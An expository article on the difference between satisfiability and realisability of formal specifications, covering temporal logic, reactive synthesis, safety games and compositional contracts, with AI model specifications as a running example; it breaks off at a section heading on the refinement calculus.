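# Satisfiability and Realisability of Formal Specifications for AI Safety

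## Specifications, safety properties and conforming systems

A formal specification is a precise statement of the behaviours that a system may show. Engineers write specifications for circuits, communication protocols and controllers, and some AI safety researchers want to write them for AI systems too, so that someone could prove the claim "this system is safe". A specification can include safety requirements without showing that any system could meet them. Computer scientists distinguish between satisfiability, which means that the requirements can all hold at once, and realisability, which means that some system can meet them whatever happens around it.

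A document might require an AI assistant to answer every request and never give a harmful answer, but this does not show that such an assistant can exist. An assistant can meet both requirements on a day when users ask only for recipes and spelling corrections. However, it does not choose what users ask, and if one of them asks for something to which every answer would be harmful, it has to break one of the requirements, no matter how skilled its builders were.

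Real documents are written more carefully than this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. Its general principles include both maximising helpfulness and minimising harm, but it limits the first "to the extent it is safe and feasible". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command", a ranking that determines which instructions apply when those of the company, developers and users conflict.

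Some rules still conflict despite the hedging. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, audited the August 2026 version of the Model Spec. They split it into 405 rules, each with the situation in which it applies and the behaviour it prescribes, and had a language model compare related rules of equal rank. For each conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, and argue that no response obeys both and that nothing else in the text resolves the conflict. The model reported 13 conflicts, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. In one of the five, a developer wants the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" translated for another program to read. One rule requires the assistant to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises.

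The five cases are not equally solid. In the weakest, a parent who has described putting a child at risk asks to hear that she is not a bad mother. One rule says that the assistant *may* be polite in such cases, and the other forbids flattery. Since the first rule permits politeness but does not require it, an assistant that withholds the reassurance breaks neither rule. The conflict in the translation case is harder to escape, but the great majority of conversations never reach it, and in those the assistant can comply throughout. Xie and colleagues use "inconsistency" to mean a situation that leaves the assistant no acceptable response, and the damage depends on whether somebody can bring that situation about.

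Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had looked for such defects less directly. They generated over 300,000 scenarios that set two values against each other and compared the answers of twelve models. In the scenarios where OpenAI's five models disagreed most, all five fell short of the Model Spec 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. When five quite different answers all fail, it suggests that the rules themselves may be defective. But the failures may also come from training, and the three AI judges that assessed compliance agreed with one another only moderately.

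### Traces, inputs and outputs

A trace is the record of inputs and outputs over one run of a system. Abadi, Lamport and Wolper's *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems* treats a specification as the set of traces it allows. (The paper uses sequences of states, but the difference doesn't matter here.) A system also determines a set of traces, all those it could ever produce. The system conforms if the specification allows every trace in that set, so a system that could produce even one disallowed trace, however rarely, does not conform.

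The set alone leaves out who controls what. *TempoBench* (2025) describes the usual setup as a game with infinitely many rounds. In each round, the environment fixes all the inputs, then the system fixes all the outputs. The environment is everything that supplies inputs the system does not choose. For an AI assistant, that means users, the web pages it reads, the tools it calls and any other agents it deals with. Abadi and Lamport (1994), in *Open Systems in TLA*, call a system an "open system" if neither it nor its builder controls its environment, and warn that no system behaves as intended if the environment is hostile enough.

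The division into inputs and outputs can determine whether a specification is realisable. Suppose a train must eventually leave the station and must never move with a door open. If the controller operates both the motor and the doors, it can easily meet both requirements. If passengers can hold a door open for as long as they like, no controller can guarantee both, even though the allowed traces are the same.

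### Safety and liveness

Roughly, a safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact:

- P is a safety property if every trace that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can put things right.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning, however unpromising, has some continuation that satisfies P.

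Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, give examples of a safety property and a liveness property for a financial planner made up of several AI agents. The safety property is that the transaction agent never invests before the planning agent has calculated the risk. An observer can detect a violation as soon as the money moves. The liveness property is that every user request eventually gets a response. An observer can never detect a violation of this property, however long the planner stays silent, because the response could still come. Adding a deadline, such as "respond within one minute", turns it into a safety property, because an observer can detect a violation once a minute has passed without a response.

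The technical sense of "safety" fits the everyday sense badly. First-come-first-served is a safety property in the sense of Alpern and Schneider, even though violating it need not harm anyone. Conversely, "if the operator orders a shutdown, the system eventually stops" is a liveness property, though most people would call it a safety requirement. Usage in the AI literature is looser still. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, use "safety property" for any formula in a temporal logic. This matters little in their setting, where an agent's plan is a finite list of actions and every required event either has or has not happened by the end of the list, but it matters more for a system with no fixed end.

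In the two-line document for the assistant, "never give a harmful answer" is a safety property and "answer every request" is a liveness property. An assistant that never answers satisfies the first, so only the demand for answers makes the document hard to satisfy. A list of prohibitions on a system's own actions is typically easy to satisfy until the system is also required to do something.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let C be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every trace except those that are in C but not in P. Then L is a liveness property, and the traces in both C and L are exactly those in P. So a requirement can always be split into what must never happen and what must eventually happen, even when its wording mixes the two.

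### The temporal operators

Specifications of this kind usually come in a temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". The most common is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. Dimitrova (2025), in *Synthesis of Infinite-State Reactive Systems (Part 1)*, presents its four main operators:

| Operator | Symbol | Meaning at a given step of a trace |
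|---|---|---|
| next | X p | p holds at the following step |
| always | G p | p holds at this step and every later one |
| eventually | F p | p holds at this step or some later one |
| until | p U q | q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that |

Her running example is an arbiter, a circuit that receives requests from two clients and grants them access to a shared resource. "Never grant both at once" becomes G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are the grants to clients 1 and 2. "Every request from client 1 eventually gets a grant" becomes G (r₁ → F g₁). The assistant's two requirements have the same logical forms, with answers in place of grants.

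The operator U ("until") requires its second condition to hold eventually. If "no investment until someone has calculated the risk", which resembles the financial planner's safety property, is written with U, then a planner that never calculates and never invests violates the formula, even though it puts nobody's money at risk. The weaker operator W does not require the calculation to take place. The two operators are easy to confuse, and the mistake is hard to see in a long formula.

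### Verification, synthesis and validation

Verification checks whether a finished system conforms to a specification. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a design, produces either a proof of conformance or a counterexample, which is a trace that violates the specification. Synthesis starts from the specification alone, and the goal is to construct a conforming system or prove that none exists.

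*Natural Synthesis* (2026) combines a language model with a model checker. In its experiments, the language model reads a temporal specification and writes a circuit, the model checker tests the circuit, and any counterexample goes back to the language model for another try. With GPT-5.5 and two rounds of repair, this method solved 1,467 (92%) of the 1,586 problems from the 2025 reactive synthesis competition, while the competition's winner, a conventional tool, had solved 1,297. If a specification is impossible to meet, solving the problem means producing a strategy for the environment that defeats every system. Of the 1,392 problems that GPT-5.5 solved before any repair, more than half (752) had impossible specifications. That proportion means little outside the competition, because the benchmarks are not a fair sample of what engineers write. But even these impossible specifications are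 well-formed and written in a precise language.

Validation, unlike verification, checks whether the specification is the right one. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, uses the old engineering distinction in which verification answers "did I build the system right?" and validation answers "did I build the right system?" If a formula does not express what people meant, a model checker cannot help, and a valid proof about the formula would establish the wrong property. Dantas and colleagues report that when language models translated plain English into a formal planning language, 96.1% of the results were grammatical but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. For LTL, the share with the right meaning ranged from 44.4% to 86.1%, depending on how the translation handled ambiguity.

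### What "it can be built" may mean

Suppose that validation has gone well and the specification says what everyone wants. Someone who then says that a conforming system "can be built" may be making any of six claims:

- The requirements are consistent: at least one trace meets them all.
- A strategy exists: some rule for picking outputs from the inputs so far meets the requirements for every input sequence that the assumptions allow.
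- A program can compute the strategy.
- The program is affordable, both to find and to run.
- Training can produce it, if it is the kind of system that learns.
- Someone can show that the finished product conforms.

Except in degenerate cases, each of the first four follows from the one below it in that group, because a program that runs within the resource limits is a program, a conforming program is a strategy, and a strategy yields at least one good trace. The converses do not hold. For example, the two-line document for the assistant is consistent, but no strategy meets it.

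A strategy that satisfies a specification may be impossible for any program to carry out. Suppose a specification requires a system to read the text of any computer program and reply correctly whether that program will ever stop. Every input has a right answer, so a strategy that always gives it exists, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can compute it. Abadi and colleagues knowingly count such specifications as realisable. Their definition allows the system to compute functions that no real computer can, and they describe realisability as "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a real implementation.

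Synthesis from LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, so the time can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a formula of size n. At n = 10, that number already has 309 digits. Engineers therefore often use more restricted languages such as GR(1), which limits the main assumptions and guarantees to things that must happen again and again. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) notes that synthesis for realisable GR(1) specifications takes only polynomial time. The results with language models suggest that the worst case is often avoidable in practice even for full LTL, at least on problems like those in the competition.

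OpenAI tested its trained models against the Model Spec and found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These scores are respectable for a long document in ordinary prose, but conformity in the sense above requires every trace to comply, so 89% compliance does not mean that a model nearly conforms.

The last claim can fail even when we already have a good system. *Natural Synthesis* also covers circuits that must work for any number of clients. Language models can write plausible ones, but no algorithm can decide in general whether such a circuit is correct for every number of clients, so the check covers only sizes up to the largest in the benchmark. A circuit that passes may well be correct for all sizes, but nobody has shown that it is. The problem is worse for the most capable AI systems, and Song and colleagues conclude that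 formal methods cannot yet give strong assurance about their behaviour.

### Other uses of "realisability"

The word "realise" has several meanings that are unrelated or only partly related. In constructive logic, a number or program realises a statement if it provides computational evidence for it, and Abadi recalls borrowing the term from there. In learning theory, a problem is realisable if the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers, and no opposing environment is involved. Philosophers of mind say a physical state realises a mental one, as when they ask whether silicon could realise pain.

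## Satisfiability and realisability defined

The assistant's two-line document (answer every request, never give a harmful answer) is consistent, yet no strategy meets it. The difference lies in the quantifiers. Let x stand for an infinite sequence of inputs, y for an infinite sequence of outputs, and φ(x, y) for the statement that the trace combining them meets the specification φ. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", the definitions are:

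| Notion | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | ∃x ∃y φ(x, y) | Some inputs and some outputs fit together |
| Strongly satisfiable | ∀x ∃y φ(x, y) | For every input sequence, some output sequence fits |
| Realisable | ∃f ∀x φ(x, f(x)) | One strategy fits every input sequence |

Here f is a strategy and f(x) is the output sequence it produces on the input sequence x. The output at step n depends only on the inputs x₀, x₁, …, xₙ. If strategies could read the whole input sequence in advance, realisability would be equivalent to strong satisfiability. Kupferman, Sadigh and Seshia, in *Synthesis with Clairvoyance*, define the same three notions but call strong satisfiability "universal satisfiability". "Every input sequence" means every possible sequence, though engineers usually restrict these with assumptions about the environment.

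Every realisable specification is strongly satisfiable. If the strategy f meets φ on all inputs, then for any input sequence x, the outputs f(x) fit x. Every strongly satisfiable specification is also satisfiable, because any single input sequence, such as the one that is 0 for ever, has outputs that fit it.

If a specification fails a satisfiability check, no system can implement it, because no trace meets it. Passing the check shows only that some trace meets the specification, which does not guarantee that a system can be built. Geatti's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Logic Specifications*, therefore treats satisfiability as a sanity check on the formula and realisability as the test of whether an implementation exists.

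### Two examples that keep the notions apart

*Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) describes a component that receives an integer and must output exactly half of it as an integer. The requirement is satisfiable, since the output 1 fits the input 2. It is not strongly satisfiable, because no integer is half of 3, and knowing future inputs would not change that. The assistant's document fails in the same way on a request to which every answer would be harmful.

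Faults of this kind can also extend over time. *Complexity of Checking Strong Satisfiability of Reactive System Specifications* (Shimakawa, Hagihara and Yonezaki, 2014) gives the example of a door with two buttons. The door must eventually open if someone presses the open button, and it must stay shut while someone presses the close button. If a person presses both buttons at once and never releases the close button, the door must eventually open but must also stay shut forever, so no output sequence satisfies both rules.

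The repair weakens the second rule, so that after someone presses the close button, the door must eventually close. The new specification is realisable, but it can be realised by an undesirable system, such as a door that opens and closes at alternate steps forever, whatever anyone presses. Realisability concerns only the rules as written, so validation is still needed to check that they are the right rules.

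The other gap, between strong satisfiability and realisability, contains specifications that a system can meet only if it knows future inputs. *A Tableau Method for the Realizability and Synthesis of Reactive Safety Specifications* (Hermo, Lucio and Sánchez, 2022) uses the formula G(s ↔ X e), where e is an input and s an output, each either 0 or 1. The formula requires the output at every step to equal the next input.

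- The formula is strongly satisfiable. Given any input sequence x, let the output at step n be xₙ₊₁. These outputs fit.
- The formula is not realisable. Take any strategy f and give it 0 as the initial input. It outputs either 0 or 1. Let the next input be the opposite value. The output at step 0 is now wrong, and nothing that f does later can mend it.

This proof applies to every strategy f, however sophisticated. Two input sequences may agree up to the present and diverge afterwards, and the specification may require different outputs for them now. A strategy has received the same inputs in both cases, so it has to give the same output. If we drop the "next" operator, the formula becomes G(s ↔ e), which a system can realise by copying its current input.

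Kupferman and colleagues describe the difference between realisability and strong satisfiability as a scale of look-ahead. With look-ahead k, the output at step n may depend on the inputs up to step n + k. Realisability corresponds to look-ahead 0 and strong satisfiability to unlimited look-ahead, while the next-input formula needs k = 1. Engineers can sometimes provide look-ahead by buffering inputs, which delays the output. But some specifications cannot be met with any finite k. For example, a specification might require the first output to indicate whether the input will ever be 1, which a system cannot determine from a finite preview containing only 0s.

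Whether a formula is realisable can also depend on who moves first in each round. Here, the environment does. Kupferman and colleagues let the system move first, which makes even G(s ↔ e) unrealisable, because the system must choose s before it sees e.

### Realisability as a game

In the game of alternating inputs and outputs, the system wins if the resulting infinite trace meets φ. Otherwise, the environment wins. A strategy that realises φ is a winning strategy for the system. Abadi and colleagues trace the mathematical study of such games to Polish taverns in the 1930s.

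Treating the environment as an opponent is a way of quantifying over everything it might do. The environment need not be malicious or have goals, and a strategy that beats a determined opponent also works against something indifferent, such as the weather. The game view also shows that environments react to what the system does, which is harder to see in the formulas.

Strong satisfiability requires that every input sequence fixed in advance have an output sequence that meets the specification. But users read the assistant's answer before deciding what to type. A reacting environment models this with a rule that picks each input based on the outputs so far. If the rule is to always send the opposite of what the system has just predicted, no system can meet the next-input specification. Knowing the rule and having unlimited time to plan do not help, because whatever the system predicts, the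 next input will be the opposite.

A specification is "weakly realisable" if, for each deterministic environment, at least one acceptable run exists. An implementer who knows precisely how the environment will behave needs only that run. Abadi and colleagues, who introduced the term, proved that this condition, though it seems much easier to meet, is equivalent to having one strategy for all environments whenever the specification is Borel. Borel specifications are a very large class that includes everything expressible in LTL. So if such a specification is unrealisable, there is a particular deterministic environment in which no system can satisfy it, even one designed with full knowledge of that environment.

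The proof uses Donald Martin's 1975 theorem that in every Borel game, one of the two players has a winning strategy. In 1953, David Gale and Frank Stewart used the axiom of choice to construct games in which neither player has a winning strategy. Abadi and colleagues, however, regard every specification they know of that leads to such a game as artificial. Because of Martin's theorem, a complete synthesis tool for LTL can always justify the answer "unrealisable" by giving a winning strategy for the environment.

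An environment strategy is harder to explain to an engineer than an ordinary counterexample. If a specification is not even strongly satisfiable, a single input sequence makes every system fail, as in the both-buttons case for the door, and a tool can print that sequence. No such sequence exists for the next-input formula, because every fixed input sequence has outputs that satisfy the formula. The tool instead has to show how the environment would respond to each thing the system might do. The engineer also cannot observe the fault by running a system, because no system meets the specification.

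Kupferman and colleagues run two easier tests first to avoid solving the game where they can. The first checks whether φ is strongly satisfiable. If it is not, φ is unrealisable. Otherwise, the second checks whether one fixed output sequence satisfies φ for all inputs. If so, φ is realisable by a machine that ignores its inputs and outputs that sequence, like the door that opens and shuts for ever. The game has to be solved only when neither test settles whether φ is realisable. In their experiments the two tests were quite often enough, and Shimakawa and colleagues likewise report that many unrealisable practical specifications already fail strong satisfiability. Specifications that are unrealisable only because they require clairvoyance seem to be rarer.

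The orderly turn-taking is an idealisation. In the more general model of Abadi and colleagues, the environment may act at any time and any number of times in a row. Even "the register eventually equals 1" is then unrealisable, because the environment can keep acting forever and prevent the system from ever setting the register. The specification may become realisable if only fair runs count, in which a system that is continually ready to act eventually gets a turn.

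### The winning region of a safety game

A game is easier to solve when the growing history of inputs and outputs is replaced with a state that records only what still affects whether the specification is met. The winning region is the set of states from which some strategy satisfies the specification whatever the environment does. For a safety property on finitely many states, one can in principle compute this region by hand.

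Gacek, Katis and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*, call the states in this region "viable". In their setting, A(s, i) means that the environment may send input i in state s, and G(s, i, s′) means that the specification permits the system to respond by moving to state s′. They define viability by an equation:

Viable(s) = for every i with A(s, i), there is an s′ with G(s, i, s′) and Viable(s′)

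A state is viable if, for every possible input, the system has a permitted response that leads to a viable state. One can prove that a specification is realisable exactly when some permitted initial state is viable.

The definition is circular because "Viable" appears on both sides, and the equation can have several solutions. If the environment always has some input to send, one useless solution is that no state is viable. Gacek and colleagues therefore take the largest set that solves the equation, its greatest fixed point. The procedure for finding it starts with all the states that do not violate the specification. Each round deletes every state in which some input leaves the system no permitted move to a surviving state, and the procedure stops when a round deletes nothing.

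As an example, take a delivery robot that works on a hill above a canal. In each round the weather makes the ground dry or icy, and then the robot moves. The specification is that it never ends up in the canal. The table lists where the robot can go from each place:

| Current state | If the ground is dry | If the ground is icy |
|---|---|---|
| Shed | Shed or Yard | Shed or Yard |
| Yard | Shed or Slope | Shed or Slope |
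| Slope | Yard or Quay | Quay |
| Quay | Slope | Canal |

The computation starts from the four states other than Canal.

1. On the Quay, ice leaves only the Canal, so round 1 deletes Quay. The Slope survives this round, because ice takes the robot from there to the Quay, which was still in the set. The set is now {Shed, Yard, Slope}.
2. On the Slope, ice leaves only the Quay, which is gone, so round 2 deletes Slope. The set is now {Shed, Yard}.
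3. From the Yard the robot can go to the Shed in any weather, and in the Shed it can stay. Round 3 deletes nothing, and {Shed, Yard} is the winning region.

The region contains exactly the states from which the robot can avoid the Canal. From any state in the region, the robot always has a move that keeps it inside, so by choosing such moves it never reaches the Canal. If a state was deleted in round k, the environment can force a violation from it within k steps. From the Slope, two icy steps are enough to force a violation.

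No rule forbids the Slope, and in dry weather a robot can cross it any number of times. If the robot's mission begins there, however, the specification is satisfiable but unrealisable: the robot has not yet broken a rule, but whether it will depends on the weather. A monitor that raises the alarm only at the water's edge does so two moves too late. The region also determines which moves are acceptable in each state: from the Yard, the robot may enter the Shed but not the Slope. Shields, which block or replace a learned system's actions, can use this information at run time.

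Two changes to the rules can each leave a specification realisable but together make it unrealisable. Suppose that frost jams the shed door, so that on an icy day the robot can leave the Yard only by the Slope. Round 3 then deletes Yard, and the region shrinks to {Shed}. The specification is still realisable, by a robot that never leaves the Shed. Suppose instead that the door works but the robot may not stay in the Shed for two rounds in a row. The region is still {Shed, Yard}, and the robot can move back and forth between them. With both changes, round 3 deletes Yard, round 4 deletes Shed, and the region is empty. No robot can then meet the specification from any starting point, although many dry-weather traces still satisfy it.

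With n states, the computation ends after at most n rounds, because every round except the last deletes at least one state. With infinitely many states, it may never end. Gacek and colleagues give an example in which a system starts at any whole number from 0 upwards, must subtract 1 at every step, and must never go below 0. A system that starts at 1,000 can run for 1,000 steps, but no starting point lasts for ever, so the specification is unrealisable. A tool that tests longer and longer finite stretches will never detect this, because some starting point lasts through each stretch. The general problem is undecidable for such systems, so the algorithms Gacek and colleagues propose rely on approximations and sometimes give no answer.

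Deletion alone is not enough for liveness requirements. If the robot must also make a delivery eventually, it can sit in the Shed forever without reaching a moment at which it has definitely failed, so no round would delete anything for failure to deliver. Algorithms for such games combine greatest fixed points, which express "stay in this set", with least fixed points, which express "reach that set in finitely many steps".

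### What the checks cost

All three notions are decidable for formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) with finitely many yes/no signals. Kupferman and colleagues note that if any strategy realises an LTL formula, then some finite-state machine does too. So whenever a strategy exists for one of these specifications, a program can compute one. This does not hold for every requirement. For example, a strategy exists for answering correctly whether any given program halts, but no program can compute it.

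What remains is the cost. The table gives the worst case for a formula of length n:

| Question | Complexity | Resources that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Is it satisfiable? | PSPACE-complete | Memory polynomial in n |
| Is it strongly satisfiable? | EXPSPACE-complete | Memory exponential in a polynomial of n |
| Is it realisable? | 2EXPTIME-complete | Time doubly exponential in a polynomial of n |

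"Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class. Shimakawa and colleagues proved the EXPSPACE result. For the other results they cite A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke, who established the complexity of satisfiability in 1985, and Roni Rosner, whose work with Amir Pnueli established the complexity of realisability. Checking strong satisfiability is harder than checking satisfiability and no harder than checking realisability. Shimakawa and colleagues leave open whether checking realisability is strictly harder than checking strong satisfiability.

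The three computational complexities come from the same construction, extended further each time. A standard method translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, a machine that reads a trace step by step and may have several possible next states at each step. The automaton's size can be exponential in n.

- For satisfiability, an algorithm only has to find one trace that the automaton accepts. It can build the automaton piece by piece during the search and never store the whole thing, which keeps the memory polynomial.
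- For strong satisfiability, the algorithm erases the outputs from the automaton and asks whether the result accepts every input sequence. This generally requires the complement of the automaton, at the price of another exponential.
- For realisability, the traditional algorithm makes the automaton deterministic, which also adds an exponential, and then solves a game on its states.

Determinism is needed for the same reason that the next-input formula fails. A nondeterministic automaton can guess, for example, that no further request will come, and accept if the guess later proves right. A system has to choose its output before it can know whether the guess is right. Kupferman and colleagues describe this requirement as what separates realisability from strong satisfiability.

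Some of the computation in synthesis is unavoidable because the implementation it has to produce can be enormous. The lecture notes *Reactive Synthesis* point out that this is true even for some short formulas. They also question the usual comparison with verification, which is in PSPACE and looks easy beside synthesis. The size of the implementation counts as part of the input in verification, where the implementation is given, but is hidden in the complexity of synthesis, which has to construct it. One response is bounded synthesis, which looks for an implementation with at most one state, then two, and so on. This works well whenever a small implementation exists.

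Much of the remaining difficulty comes from translating the specification into an automaton. *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) notes that deciding realisability takes polynomial time if the specification is already a deterministic automaton in which the system only has to reach a goal state. The difficulty also depends on the algorithm. Hermo and colleagues consider the rule that whenever an input e is true, the output s must stay true for the next 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A method that represents each step of the countdown as a separate state would have far too many states to process. Their method treats the interval as a number and establishes realisability after examining two successive states.

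The table describes the worst formulas, so it is a poor guide to how long any given one will take. In 1989 Abadi and colleagues wrote in passing that automatic synthesis "rarely produces usable results". The competition results in *Natural Synthesis* have since made that remark out of date. The theorem still holds, so no method can be fast on all LTL formulas. But an engineer who skips the realisability check because it is "doubly exponential" may be avoiding a computation that would take less than a second.

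Restricted languages such as GR(1) offer a firmer promise. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, give its central form:

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

GF p ("always eventually p") means that p holds infinitely often. The formula therefore means that if the environment makes each of the conditions p₁ to pₘ true infinitely often, the system must do the same for each of q₁ to qₙ. The engineer also specifies which moves the environment and the system may make at each step.

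The form can also express some rules that are not of the type GF q, if we add memory. The arbiter's rule "every request from client 1 eventually gets a grant" is one example. With one extra bit that records whether client 1 has an unanswered request, we can restate the rule in the form GF q as "again and again, client 1 has no unanswered request".

GR(1) synthesis takes less computation because the engineer writes the specification as a set of small deterministic automata. No program then has to translate a formula into an automaton or make the result deterministic, both of which take a lot of computation. The goal of the remaining game is simple enough to solve with nested fixed points. For m assumptions, n guarantees and N states, the number of steps is proportional to m × n × N², where each step handles a whole set of states at once. With two assumptions, three guarantees and 1,000 states,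 that is roughly six million steps.

However, "polynomial" here means polynomial in N, not in the length of the text, and N can be large. It is the product of the sizes of all the automata, and 30 yes/no signals already allow about a billion states. GR(1) also cannot express everything LTL can. Bloem and colleagues argue that this loss is tolerable, and support their claim with two hardware designs, an IBM buffer and an arbiter for a widely used on-chip bus. They say earlier work on synthesis had tackled only toy examples such as traffic lights and lifts.

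### From Church's problem to the correction of 1989

The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957 for circuits that must meet a logical requirement on their inputs and outputs. In 1969 J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved it by treating it as an infinite game, and Michael Rabin developed another solution using automata that read infinite trees. Both approaches correctly treated the inputs as something the circuit has to handle. But they started from a logic so concise that the computation needed for synthesis grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, and nobody could use them for design.

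Temporal logic made the problem look more approachable. In the early 1980s Edmund Clarke and E. Allen Emerson, and separately Zohar Manna and Pierre Wolper, published methods for deriving programs from temporal specifications. They used a tableau to search systematically for a model of the specification, then read the program off the model. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*, summarises their shared conclusion that a specification is realisable if and only if it is satisfiable.

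Pnueli objects that, for the arbiter, such a method produces solutions that are acceptable only if the environment cooperates fully. A model of the arbiter's formula might be a loop in which client 1 asks and gets its grant, then client 2 does the same, and so on forever. This loop satisfies every requirement, but the program has no next step if both clients ask at once. Hermo and colleagues show the same problem with the next-input formula, where an ordinary tableau picks an output and then sets the next input to match it, as if the system controlled the environment.

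Abadi and colleagues describe the earlier methods more charitably, as methods for closed systems, which have no environment. If the same people write the arbiter and both of its clients, then no input is outside their control. The quantifier "for every input sequence" has nothing to range over, and satisfiability is the right property to check. The inference fails only when someone applies it to an open system. Abadi and colleagues attribute that failure to the specification constraining part of the world that the implementer does not control. A specification that contains only safety properties is unrealisable exactly when it constrains the environment, that is, when the environment can bring about what the specification forbids by its own moves.

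Several researchers made the correction at about the same time. In 1989 Pnueli and Rosner published a synthesis method for LTL that treats the environment as an adversary, and Abadi, Lamport and Wolper published their analysis of realisability. Wolper had also helped to create the earlier approach. Lamport later recalled that several people had the idea independently, and Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Fair Realizability and Synthesis*, also credits David Dill and Howard Wong-Toi.

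Pnueli and Rosner's method was correct, but it translated the formula into a nondeterministic automaton and then into a deterministic one, and together these steps required a doubly exponential amount of computation. According to Bloem and colleagues, practitioners concluded that synthesis was hopelessly intractable, and many never tried it. Checking satisfiability took less computation and remained a tempting substitute. Abadi and colleagues had warned that a proof about several processes working together may be meaningless if no one has checked that each process is realisable. A quarter of a century later, Gacek and colleagues saw students make this mistake in a classroom exercise on a microwave oven, where they used a tool that checked their requirements only for consistency.

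## Safety proofs that rest on components nobody can build

Engineers rarely prove a large system safe in one piece. They give each component a contract, which pairs an assumption about the component's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs, and then prove that the contracts together imply what the whole system must do. The students with the microwave oven used AGREE (Assume-Guarantee Reasoning Environment), a tool for such proofs from the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota. Backes and colleagues describe the two things it has to prove. Each component's assumption must follow from the system's own assumptions and the guarantees of the components. The system's guarantee must then follow in the same way:

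(system assumptions so far) ∧ (all component guarantees so far) → system guarantee

The approach is attractive because neither step involves an actual component, so a team can finish the proof at the design stage and hand each contract to a supplier. If every supplier delivers what its contract specifies, the assembled product should work. But a supplier can do this only if its contract is realisable, and neither step tests that.

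### The microwave oven

Gacek and colleagues ran an exercise in a graduate class on software architecture. Six teams of four students specified the control software for a simplified oven, with one component for the heating element and one for the display panel. Each team had to formalise the component requirements and use them to prove three safety requirements for the whole oven. All six teams completed the proofs, but only one had written component requirements that could be implemented.

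One of the other teams gave its oven these two guarantees:

- While the oven is cooking, the number of seconds left goes down by at least one at every step.
- If the keypad is enabled and nobody is pressing a digit, the number of seconds stays the same.

In these rules, the display component controls only the number of seconds. The person at the oven decides whether to press a digit, and the cooking mode and keypad state are also set outside the display. Suppose 30 seconds are left, the oven is cooking, the keypad is enabled and nobody touches it. The first guarantee requires the next value to be 29 or less, and the second requires it to be exactly 30, so no legal next state exists. The environment can produce this combination whatever the display has done before, so the winning region is empty.

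This contract passed AGREE's existing consistency check, which shows only that all the guarantees can hold together. They do, for example, in an oven that never cooks or one that disables its keypad during cooking.

Another student team required the displayed seconds to go down by exactly one during cooking, and to be zero when the keypad has just been enabled and nobody is pressing a digit. Gacek and colleagues trace the conflict between these requirements to a missing assumption that the keypad is never enabled while the oven is cooking. A real oven may well behave like that, but once the assumption is in the display's contract, the students also have to prove that the rest of the oven satisfies it.

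### Why an impossible component makes the proof easier

The students' proofs contained no logical error. Every trace that meets the component guarantees also meets the system requirements. However, no trace that meets the display's contract includes a moment when cooking is under way, the keypad is enabled and nobody is pressing a key, so the proofs don't cover that situation.

The two guarantees imply that the oven never cooks while the keypad is enabled and nobody is pressing a digit, which looks like a safety interlock. A system proof could use this property. But the display cannot control the heating element, and its contract only concerns arithmetic on a counter. In a real oven, the element would keep heating and the display would break one of its guarantees.

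Abadi and colleagues showed that an unrealisable safety specification constrains its environment, which explains what has gone wrong here. The display's contract restricts what the rest of the oven may do, but the restriction is hidden in a guarantee, so it is treated in the proof as something the display delivers. If the contract had stated the restriction as an assumption, it would also have been necessary to prove that the rest of the oven satisfies it.

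More generally, if a component guarantee is strong enough to prove a system requirement, every stronger guarantee proves it too, because a stronger guarantee allows fewer traces and so fewer that could violate the requirement. The strongest guarantee allows no traces and proves every requirement, just as contradictory premises prove every statement in a proof assistant such as Lean. A consistency check catches only this extreme. The display's contract rules out all traces for some inputs but not others, so a proof that relies on it is vacuous for some inputs and meaningful for the rest, which makes the fault much harder to notice.

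Gacek and colleagues report that, in both industry and the classroom, engineers trying to complete a compositional proof can end up changing component requirements until nobody can implement them. When a proof fails, the model checker prints a counterexample, and the quickest way to get rid of it is to strengthen some component's guarantee. Adding a guarantee can never break a proof that already works, so the proof doesn't show when the guarantees have become impossible to implement.

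Requirements may also change to fit an existing implementation. On a flight control project, Backes and colleagues had both the design and the requirements for one component, and when the two disagreed, they often amended the requirements. A method that proves the system before ordering the components delays that correction.

AGREE does block another kind of empty proof, one that relies on circular reasoning. Suppose two components each guarantee a positive output as long as their input is positive, and an engineer wires them in a loop. Each component's assumption then seems to follow from the other's guarantee, but neither is established independently. AGREE puts the components in a fixed order so that their guarantees cannot support each other's assumptions within the same step. This makes the reasoning from contracts sound, but it does not show that the components can be built.

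### Miracles in the refinement calculus

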